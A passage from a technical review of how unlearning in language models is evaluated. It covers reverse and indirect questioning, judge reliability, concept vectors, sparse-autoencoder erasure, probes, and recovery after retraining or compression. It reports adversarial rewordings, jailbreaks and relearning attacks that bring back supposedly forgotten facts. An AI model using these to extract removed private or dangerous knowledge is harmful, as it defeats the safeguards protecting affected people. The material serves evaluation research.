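With the older training data, RMU looked excellent on direct questions, which drew out only one of the 25 facts. Adding indirect questions raised the total to 20, and adding reverse questions raised it to 25. A separate check suggests why. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten harmless questions that contained the word "Challenger", including one about its spelling, but gave plausible answers when the researchers wrote the word in lowercase. They conclude that the model had learned a filter for the capitalized word. Indirect and reverse questions leave that word out, so the filter would not affect them.

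A model could score 100 percent on the reverse questions by guessing "Challenger" each time, since every reverse question about this target has the same answer and NASA lost only two shuttles. Those answers still count as failures under the NTT definition because they name the target. But the 80 percent is better evidence that RMU left the individual facts in place, since few models would guess 73 seconds.

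### What better training data changed

SUITE's training data adds reverse questions to the forget set, reserves indirect questions for the test, and has a much more detailed retain set. With this data, the share of facts remaining after NPO fell from 96 to 12 percent. Gradient difference preserved almost twice as much other knowledge, but NPO preserved no more than before. Peleg and colleagues changed the forget and retain sets together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, NPO's fall from 92 to 0 percent on reverse questions would be hard to explain without the reverse questions in training.

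RMU was the exception, and poor tuning doesn't seem to be the reason. Even the highest learning rate tested left 76 percent of the facts intact, and at that rate the model scored 23.5 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

The results matter for self-generated forget sets because the two newest methods each write questions in only one direction. Kim and colleagues' CONFS names the target in the question, while Li and colleagues' method makes the target the answer. NPO's scores suggest that training in one direction can have almost no effect in the other. The NTT ablation also supports this, since Mistral still named the target in most passages after training with the triplet loss alone. A program could turn every generated fact into both kinds of question with little extra work.

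### Testing for knowledge lost by accident

Since a model can pass any forgetting test by refusing every question, SUITE also includes questions about things the model should still know. For each target, the researchers arranged other subjects in tiers by how close they are to the target. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers facts about the shuttle itself apart from the accident, such as the year of its first flight. Tier 1 is the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 3 is Chernobyl, tier 10 is a bridge collapse in 1940, and tier 15 is the International Space Station. The last five tiers appear only in the test.

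Three further groups of questions test for cruder mistakes. Syntactic questions copy the form of a forget question but change the subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Lexical questions use a word from the forget set in another sense, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, part of the Pacific Ocean floor. The third group covers general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with the older design.

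| Method | The shuttle itself | Same form | Same word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| PDU | 12 | 20 | 64 | 87 |
| RMU | 0 | 34 | 56 | 84 |
| JensUn | 0 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 36 | 70 | 87 |

General knowledge hardly changed for most methods, but four of the six models could no longer answer any questions about the shuttle itself. A test limited to general knowledge would have missed this damage. The word "Challenger" had appeared in these models' training only in questions they had to forget, so the training didn't separate the disaster from the rest of the shuttle's history. With SUITE's training data, which makes that distinction, JensUn++ recovered to 36 percent on tier 0.

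The older design also hid this damage because it tested retention with reworded versions of the retain questions used in training. On those questions, NPO's score rose from 27.7 percent in the original model to 76.5 percent, because the retain term had taught the model the answers. On new questions about the same five subjects, the score fell from 36.0 to 20.8 percent.

These tests are harder than the NTT comparison with people picked at random. But people still have to choose where a concept's boundary lies. Peleg and colleagues decided that the shuttle's first flight lies outside the Challenger disaster, but someone who asked a model to forget the whole shuttle would want that flight forgotten too.

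### Refusals, jailbreaks and a zero that did not last

JensUn++ trains the model to give a fixed refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Half the time, the refusal comes straight after the question. Otherwise, JensUn++ first inserts part or all of the correct answer, with the probability of inserting i tokens proportional to 1/i. For a three-token answer, it inserts one token in 27 percent of all cases, two in 14 percent and all three in 9 percent. The model therefore learns to refuse even after it has started to answer.

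Without this step, the model still revealed 48 percent of the Challenger facts under questioning, even though its training loss had fallen below one millionth. A model can therefore learn to refuse the training questions almost perfectly and still reveal about half of the facts when asked other questions.

The researchers chose each method's settings by its results on the Challenger questions, so the zeros there partly result from that choice, as in the NTT experiments. The other three targets are a fairer test. When the researchers made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn all four targets one after another, JensUn++ left no facts about Salem or Jobs and 12 percent of those about Spears. Averaged over the four targets, it left 3 percent, compared with 14 to 38 percent for the other four methods tested there.

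The other methods also tended to leave the model incoherent. Between 25 and 84 percent of their answers to forget questions were gibberish, and some of the readable answers were worse. When asked about an incident before Spears's conservatorship, the models trained with gradient difference and NPO invented sexual scandals, which the NTT formula would allow.

Peleg and colleagues then rewrote the direct questions in ten adversarial ways, including French, Spanish, riddles, role-play and letters replaced by digits. In the sequential experiments, this raised the share of revealed facts by at most 2 points. With PDU on Llama, after all four removals, direct questions revealed nothing and the adversarial versions revealed 5 percent, while reverse questions revealed 18 percent and indirect questions 20 percent. The adversarial versions may have revealed less because most of them still resembled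 the direct questions used in training.

The best result came from Ministral-3-3B, another small model, which was trained to forget the four targets at once. After JensUn++, neither the ordinary nor the adversarial questions revealed any of the 100 facts. But after further training on its retain questions, the model revealed 23 percent of the facts. The retain questions contain none of them, so most or all of the facts it revealed must have survived the unlearning, even though the full set of questions had not revealed them.

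### Facts that follow from other facts

To answer an indirect question in SUITE, the model has to identify the disaster and then recall the number. It can't work out the number from anything else, so a correct answer shows that it still retains that fact. Other facts can be deduced, as with the Weasley siblings and their parents.

Peleg and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to measure leaks through related knowledge. They say that Wei and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that removed facts can resurface through correlated facts the model keeps, but covers only relations from the YAGO knowledge graph. Shah and colleagues' *The Unlearning Mirage* (2025) asks multi-step questions based on a graph that a model built. Peleg and colleagues object that such a graph can put facts meant to be forgotten into the retain set, and vice versa. Correctly answering a question about such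 a fact would then lower a model's forgetting score and raise its retention score.

Deduction is most dangerous when a person wants only one fact removed. If a model no longer states someone's diagnosis but can still name the drug they take, any user can guess the diagnosis. Removing the whole person prevents this, because the model must forget the drug too. Facts attached to a description rather than a name remain, such as the statement that the author of *Blue Ice* was born in Tromsø.

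A deduced answer is not a failure under the retraining standard if a retrained model could make the same deduction, but it is a failure for someone who wants the information to be unavailable. A tester could tell deduced facts from remembered ones by asking the same questions of a model that never learned the deleted fact. This is practical for invented people but not for real ones.

### Text derived from the forgotten text

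Jia and colleagues measure how familiar related text is to a model, without asking it questions. In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to remove one of the novels. They scored each sentence of the fan fiction based on that novel with Min-k%, a measure based on the probabilities of a sentence's least likely tokens. Sentences appeared less forgotten when the model's internal representations of them were less similar to those of the novel.

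That isn't surprising if the model also trained on the fan fiction, as the description suggests. Its familiarity with those sentences could come from that training alone, even if it kept nothing from the novel.

Their main method, Proximal Surrogate Generation, doesn't need fan fiction. It works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the original model a little further on the text to forget.
2. Rephrase each sentence repeatedly, choosing words that the copy favours and pushing the sentence away from the original text in the model's internal representation.
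3. Keep a sentence only if the copy finds it clearly more probable than the original model does, if it is fluent, and if it is far enough from the original text.

The first condition in step 3 is supposed to guarantee that the sentence contains something learned from the deleted text, and the second removes gibberish. About 100 such sentences are enough for a test.

Jia and colleagues used two methods, NPO and RMU, to separately remove a novel, a set of toxic comments and a set of texts on biological weapons from each of three models. They scored the 18 resulting models with seven standard measures, first on the deleted text and then on the derived sentences. The two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1 percent of the 126 comparisons, and the derived sentences mostly appeared less forgotten.

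These results show that the measures depend heavily on which text a tester picks, but they are weaker evidence that knowledge survived. The derived sentences come from the model's own rephrasing, and a filter removes any to which the model assigns low probability, so it may rate them as likely for reasons unrelated to the deleted text. Scoring the same sentences with a model not trained on the novel would settle this. The researchers rule out retraining as too expensive, but their novel appeared after Llama-3's training data ended, so a copy trained on only the other eleven would have been a reasonable substitute.

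### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Unlearning usually aims to remove everything about a private person, but with a subject like cybersecurity, a developer may want the model to refuse to write a program that steals passwords and still explain how to protect passwords. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests this with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts on 68 concepts, such as social engineering, disinformation and encryption. The harmful texts are GPT-3.5 answers from an existing dataset, and GPT-5 wrote a harmless counterpart for each.

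They trained each model on both halves, then tried to remove the harmful one. A language model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers to harmful questions for harm and the answers to harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The difference between the two scores is the separation. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
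| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own predictions, adjusted to make the unwanted words less likely. The model in the last row never saw the harmful texts, so it serves as the retraining ideal. RMU came closest but reached only half of that model's separation.

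Gradient ascent would have ranked first on a test with only harmful questions. The model it produced had a harm score as low as the original model's, but was nearly useless on the harmless questions too. RMU did better in larger Qwen models, with its separation rising from 0.26 at 3 billion weights to 0.53 at 32 billion.

The model affected which concepts could be separated more than the method did. For example, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

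The original Llama-3.1-8B is a working chatbot, yet its helpfulness score was oddly low, at 0.26 on ordinary questions such as how to protect user data. Training on GPT-5's answers raised this to 0.67. The judge's scores may have reflected GPT-5's style as well as usefulness. Kale and Harris acknowledge that a judge from the same model family as GPT-5 may favour text like its own, and that they derived the test questions from the training answers, so the test partly measures memorization.

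### Asking again

All these tests ask one question and score one answer, but people who use chatbots argue with the answers they get. Pan and Wang tested what happens after the first answer, using WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. In one condition, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and stopped it from choosing that option again. In another, they only asked it to reconsider, without saying whether it had been right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3-8B.

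| Model | First answer | Told of errors | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| NPO with a retain term | 25.4 | 70.9 | 52.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |

The middle column has a different baseline of 50 percent, which is the score a model would get by guessing. It would get a quarter of the questions right at first, then a third of the remaining three quarters, since three options are left (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 50 percent). NPO's 70.2 percent is well above this baseline, while RMU's 53.8 percent is close to it.

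The last column is stronger evidence, because the request to reconsider gives the model no information. The NPO model changed its choice on 26 percent of the questions, and its score rose by almost 23 points. At least 88 percent of the changes must therefore have been to the correct answer, compared with the third expected from blind guessing. The effect was much smaller on the study's other model, Zephyr-7B, where plain NPO's score rose only from 24.7 to 25.1 percent.

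The first answers were also misleading because, after gradient ascent and NPO, the Llama models had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on almost any subject. Their MMLU scores had fallen from 57 percent to between 25 and 30 percent. Asking again probably restored some of that general ability, and correct biology answers came back with it. These models are poor examples of selective unlearning, but they clearly show that a score at the level of guessing doesn't mean the knowledge has gone.

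The RMU model kept its MMLU score at 55.2 percent and revealed little when questioned again. But after a conversation that included WMDP biology questions, its MMLU score fell to 23.0 percent, so a few questions on the unlearned subject left it unable to answer questions on other subjects.

Earlier conversation had a smaller effect on forgetting. With NPO on Llama, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 25.3 percent to 31.3 percent after a dialogue about biology, and to 31.8 percent after multiple-choice questions about sociology. The format of the conversation seems to have mattered at least as much as its subject. Pan and Wang also found that higher learning rates made recovery less likely, but the models then mostly stopped changing their answers at all. Pan and Wang did not test removing a person, so it is unknown whether an unlearned model would name Taylor Swift after a second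 request.

### Errors in automatic judging

Such tests produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers have language models grade them. The reliability of these judges depends on the task. Peleg and colleagues asked 14 people to check their judge, a Qwen model, on two of its tasks. The judge and the people disagreed about whether an answer was gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases. When people chose the better of two answers, they were unanimous only about half the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict in 55.3 percent of cases, excluding pairs it called a tie both times. The researchers therefore counted a win only if the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

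They did not repeat the check for the most important task, deciding whether an answer reveals a fact, and instead relied on an earlier paper's validation. The instructions for that task contain at least one questionable rule. Under this rule, "the right one" counts as a revealing answer to which of the Challenger's boosters failed, on the grounds that nobody could guess it, although the shuttle had only two boosters.

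Kale and Harris measured agreement between their judge and two human annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected from chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

In the researchers' first check, on 200 answers, kappa averaged 0.44, which would mean 72 percent agreement if chance agreement were 50 percent. The judge's instructions included examples, and it sometimes seemed to score answers by their similarity to them. After the researchers replaced the examples with explicit criteria, kappa rose to 0.72 on a new sample, or 86 percent agreement at the same chance level. SUITE's judge works from a long list of examples, many of them about the Challenger, so the same comparison would be worth running there.

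Small error rates also add up under SUITE's strict rule. If a tester asks all three kinds of question in 16 wordings, each with and without other questions before it, the judge grades 3 × 16 × 2 = 96 answers per fact. If the judge wrongly reported a leak in one answer out of 1,000, independently each time, it would count 1 − 0.999^96 ≈ 9 percent of fully forgotten facts as known. JensUn++ reached zero on several targets, so the judge must make fewer errors than that on plain refusals, which are easy to grade. It may make more on the garbled answers that other methods produce, and it could also miss a fact that those answers contain.

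## Tests inside the network: is the knowledge gone or only silent?

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about Sibelius may have lost the facts, or its training may only have stopped it from stating them. Xu and colleagues call this second case behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but leaves the target's influence potentially recoverable. A tester can't reliably distinguish suppression from removal by asking questions alone, because a thoroughly suppressed model and a model that never learned about Sibelius can give the same answers. A tester who has the weights can also look for traces of the knowledge inside the network, or check how easily the knowledge comes back.

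### When suppression is not enough

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of forgetting. Behavioural suppression changes only the model's answers. Representation-level attenuation weakens the internal signals that carry the information. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. The researchers consider suppression enough for copyrighted text in ordinary use, where the harm is that the model reproduces a passage for a user. They ask for at least attenuation for memorized personal data and true forgetting for dangerous knowledge, but none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

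It also matters who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers and control further training. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control and can't recall the copies. Users routinely retrain open models and compress them to fit on smaller computers, so suppressed facts about a person could return without anyone trying to recover them. Suppression may also fail the European regulators' extraction test.

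### Reading a concept from a vector

Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running total called the hidden state. Earlier research suggests that much of a model's factual knowledge sits in one part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The output of an MLP is a weighted sum:

o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The vectors v are fixed weights, but the activations m depend on the text, so a vector may contribute a lot to one sentence and almost nothing to another. LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 of these vectors in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in total.

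After the last layer, the model scores every token by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix with one row per token. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply this matrix to a single vector v, so a token with row e gets the score e · v. Suppose the rows are (3, 0) for "Hogwarts", (2, 1) for "wand" and (−1, 2) for "tax". The vector v = (1, 0) gives them scores of 3, 2 and −1, so adding v to the hidden state shifts the model toward writing about Hogwarts rather than tax. In their Harry Potter example, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". They call a vector with such a clear theme a concept vector.

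To build their benchmark, ConceptVectors, the researchers searched the open models LLaMA-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They discarded 30 percent of the vectors in each layer based on average token score. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector shared a theme, and the researchers picked specific concepts by hand from the best-rated vectors. They used only the middle and upper layers because vectors in early layers mostly had broad themes, such as Italian culture, or grammatical ones, such as plural verbs.

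Because a clear theme doesn't prove that the model uses a vector to answer questions, the researchers added random noise to one vector at a time and compared the model's answers before and after. They kept a vector only if answers about its concept changed substantially while answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This removed 19 percent of the candidates in LLaMA, leaving 105 vectors, and 27 percent in OLMo, leaving 180.

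### What unlearning did to the vectors

The table shows results for LLaMA. The first column of numbers compares a vector's top tokens before and after unlearning, and the other two compare the model's answers. A score of 1 means no change.

| Method | Top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
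| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, which edits individual facts | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct damage to the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The token score is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists combined. A score of 0.988 means that about 199 of the 200 tokens in each list stayed the same. In OLMo, gradient ascent and NPO replaced three or four tokens. The vectors that had helped to produce the answers hardly changed, even though the answers changed a great deal.

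These models are poor examples of selective unlearning, though, because their answers about other concepts changed almost as much. BLEU, the metric used to score the answers, measures shared wording, so a low score doesn't show that an answer became wrong.

Directly damaging the concept vector was far more selective, but the comparison favours this method. The researchers specified which vector to damage, and they had already used the same questions to filter the benchmark for vectors where damage has this selective effect. The score of 0.532 also means that the model still gave similar answers about the concept much of the time. Other weights must hold part of the knowledge, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

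The formula for the MLP's output shows that a model can change its answers by lowering m, without changing v. On questions about ten concepts, the average activation of the concept vector was 2.50 in the original LLaMA, 2.14 after gradient difference, and 1.42 after DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The strongest of six jailbreaks raised the activation to 3.51 after gradient difference and 2.92 after DPO, both above the original model's level without a jailbreak. It also raised the original model's activation to 4.02, so it seems to raise these activations in any model rather than specifically reverse unlearning. But it could activate the vectors in the unlearned models only because they were still there.

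Damaging the vectors made the jailbreaks less effective. In LLaMA, it kept the overlap with the original answers at 0.05 or less under jailbreaks, while the score on other concepts stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. Fine-tuning methods that preserved other concepts equally well left an overlap more than 0.4 higher. The researchers ran this test on ten concepts whose vectors held more of the relevant knowledge than average, so the results may overstate how well the approach works.

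An intact concept vector is therefore good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, but a damaged one doesn't prove that it was removed. The test also can't be run on every target. ConceptVectors covers common concepts that have a clear vector, and Hong and colleagues note that models may store rarer knowledge less visibly, so a private person probably has no such vector.

### Erasing features from the weights

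A single vector often mixes several concepts, and a single concept is often spread over many vectors. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, deal with this using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a vector down into features, most of which have a single recognizable theme. Their method, PISCES, works as follows:

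1. Find the features whose top tokens match the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Break every MLP vector down into features, and select the vectors in which a matching feature is strong.
3. In those vectors, replace the feature's strength with a negative number, and rebuild the vector.

For example, suppose a vector is 0.9 × (Harry Potter) + 0.4 × (boarding schools), and 0.9 is the highest value of the Potter feature in any vector. If the researchers set the strength of the edit to 1, the new vector is −0.9 × (Harry Potter) + 0.4 × (boarding schools). It now pushes the model away from Harry Potter but still contributes to text about schools.

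The researchers erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from two models. They then trained each model a little further on text about the concept, after removing any passages that answered the test questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model and method | Concept, after erasure | Concept, after further training | Similar subjects | MMLU |
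|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B: ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B: RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B: PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: MEMIT | 24.5 | 100.8 | 58.7 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 102.3 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: ELM | 21.2 | 103.1 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
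| Llama-3.1-8B: RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES both scored about 8 percent on the question test, so that test alone could not distinguish them. After further training, RMU returned almost to the original level and PISCES to about two thirds of it. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted further training as well as PISCES did, but it had damaged the model so badly that its resistance may be weak evidence of erasure.

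PISCES didn't remove everything either, since accuracy rose by 37 points on Gemma and 58 on Llama. Some of that rise could come from new learning, because text about a subject can help a model guess answers that the text doesn't contain.

The method also depends on the autoencoder having a feature for the concept. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as baseball, golf and the Republic of Ireland, and less well for uranium. Like the search for concept vectors, it would probably find nothing to edit for a little-known person.

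Of the methods compared here, MEMIT and AlphaEdit come closest to using a list of triplets, because they edit individual facts, though they can edit many at once. Gur-Arieh and colleagues share the NTT group's objection that someone must first list every fact. On Llama, both methods lost all their effect after further training, but this is only indirect evidence about triplets because MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit facts differently from the NTT method.

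### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on the hidden states a model produces as it reads. A simple probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, σ converts any number into a probability, and w and b are the probe's own weights. To check whether a model still has Marta Oskelund's nationality, a tester could train a probe to recognize Norwegians among people the model should remember, then apply it to the hidden state after her name. Some researchers have used probes for erasure as well. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes work that trains a classifier to detect an attribute and then changes the model until the classifier can't.

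A probe may find information the model doesn't use. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, h = (h₁, h₂), and the later layers use only h₁ to produce answers. If h₂ is high for Norwegians, a probe with w = (0, 1) will identify them, although changing h₂ would never change an answer. In Oskelund's case, h₂ might reflect only that her name looks Scandinavian, and it could also be high in a model that was never trained on text about her.

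A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because a simple classifier can miss a complicated pattern. One check is to run the same probe on a model that never learned about the target. Another is to alter the part of the hidden state the probe relies on and see whether the model's answers change, much as Hong and colleagues did by adding noise to their vectors.

A large change inside the network doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared internal change with later recovery in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous knowledge. RMU and a variant of it changed the model's internal structure a lot for the target subject and little elsewhere, which looks like precise removal. But after light retraining, the two resulting models regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Across 11 models, larger internal changes went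 with larger recoveries (a rank correlation of 0.65), partly because models that unlearning barely changed had little to regain.

### Recovery after light retraining

Retraining tests don't require anyone to know where a fact is stored. They are most convincing when the new training text leaves out the forgotten content, since any facts that return must then have survived in the weights or follow from other information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even after training on harmless data that leaves it out. Similarly, Peleg and colleagues' best model regained some facts after more training on its retain questions.

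*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned TOFU models on the forgotten texts themselves, a test that mixes recovery with new learning. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model retrained without the data.

Researchers have suggested two explanations for such fast recovery. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), small changes near a model's output can ruin its test scores while leaving its internal features intact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most unlearning methods change the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most, called the dominant components, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. Changes to the minor components last longer, so the paper proposes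 a method that targets them.

Recovery isn't inevitable. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also reports a case in which forgetting seemed irreversible and did not wreck the model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) took models that had unlearned a tenth of a dataset and retrained them on a small sample of it. It then measured how much of an answer each model needed in its prompt to complete the rest. On this measure, a model that had unlearned the data through NPO with a different rule for updating the weights stayed close to one that had never seen the data. This is the most encouraging of these results, though it tests only one way of bringing the knowledge back.

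### Recovery after compression

Many users compress open models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Yoon and colleagues cite work showing that quantization can also reveal supposedly forgotten information.

Rounding is a likely explanation. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.409, and compression then rounds every weight to the nearest 0.05. Both values become 0.40, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Larger changes are more likely to survive rounding, but they also tend to damage other knowledge.

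### A model that never learned the target

If an unlearned model's score rises after a little more training on new text, measuring how much of the rise is recovered knowledge requires a comparison with a model that never had that knowledge. Suppose the unlearned model goes from 10 to 50 percent on questions about a person. If a model that never learned about that person also goes from 10 to 50 percent after the same training, the new text explains the whole rise. If that model stays at 10 percent, the knowledge was still in the unlearned model. The results for PISCES lack this comparison, so we can't tell how much of its 37-point and 58-point rises was recovery.

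A retrained model would also show what a probe can work out from a name alone and which answers a model can guess. Yoon and colleagues point out that TOFU and another benchmark, MUSE, provide such a model, but that several later studies used TOFU without it. RWKU, which covers real people, doesn't provide one.

For real people, the compute needed for retraining is only part of the problem. Xu and colleagues note that a model may have learned a fact from unknown records, which leaves no defined subset of the data to exclude. Fine-tuned models like those in TOFU avoid this problem, but they may store their facts differently from facts learned in the original training. A control that takes less compute would be to give the original model the same extra training about an invented person with a similar life. If the unlearned model learned the real person's details much faster than the original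 model learned the invented ones, that would suggest the unlearned model had kept some of the real details.

### What to expect from triplet-based unlearning

Yamashita and colleagues don't report testing the triplet method by retraining, compression, probing or inspecting the weights, and none of the results above covers that method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite NTT's 2024 version as one of the methods closest to their aim but didn't include it in their comparison. Kim and colleagues add a membership inference test on RWKU, and they say CONFS did as well as or better than the benchmark's own forget set. That test is also based on how a model responds to text. The following is therefore inferred from the loss functions.

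Both NTT losses depend only on the probabilities of text. Write L for either loss and g for its gradient with respect to the MLP's output o. Since o is the sum of the terms mⱼvⱼ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂vⱼ = mⱼ g and ∂L/∂mⱼ = g · vⱼ

Training can therefore weaken what a vector contributes by changing either the vector or the earlier weights that set its activation. The losses do not favour changing the vector. Hong and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO left concept vectors almost intact, and the triplet method uses the same two objectives on different text. Most likely, it also leaves the vectors largely intact, and light retraining would restore many of the facts.

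Compression could also undo some of the unlearning. For Mistral, NTT's learning rates over 50 rounds add up to about 0.00012 for each of the two losses, or 0.00024 in total. Common optimizers such as Adam move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the program uses such an optimizer and takes one step per loss in each round, few weights would move by more than about 0.00024. Four-bit compression typically rounds the weights of such models in steps of several thousandths, so most weights would round to the same value as before unlearning.

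The method trains against several wordings of each fact, covers both the name and the facts, and keeps prompting the model for more triplets. It may therefore block more routes to the knowledge than training on a fixed list would, which might make the removal last longer. But because training stops early, the right answers may still be nearly as likely as the ones the model now gives.

This would be fairly easy to test, because Yamashita and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues both used Llama-3.1-8B, and Harry Potter was one of the eleven concepts that PISCES erased. Someone could remove Harry Potter from that model with triplets, repeat the further training, and compare the result with PISCES's average of 65.4 percent across all eleven.
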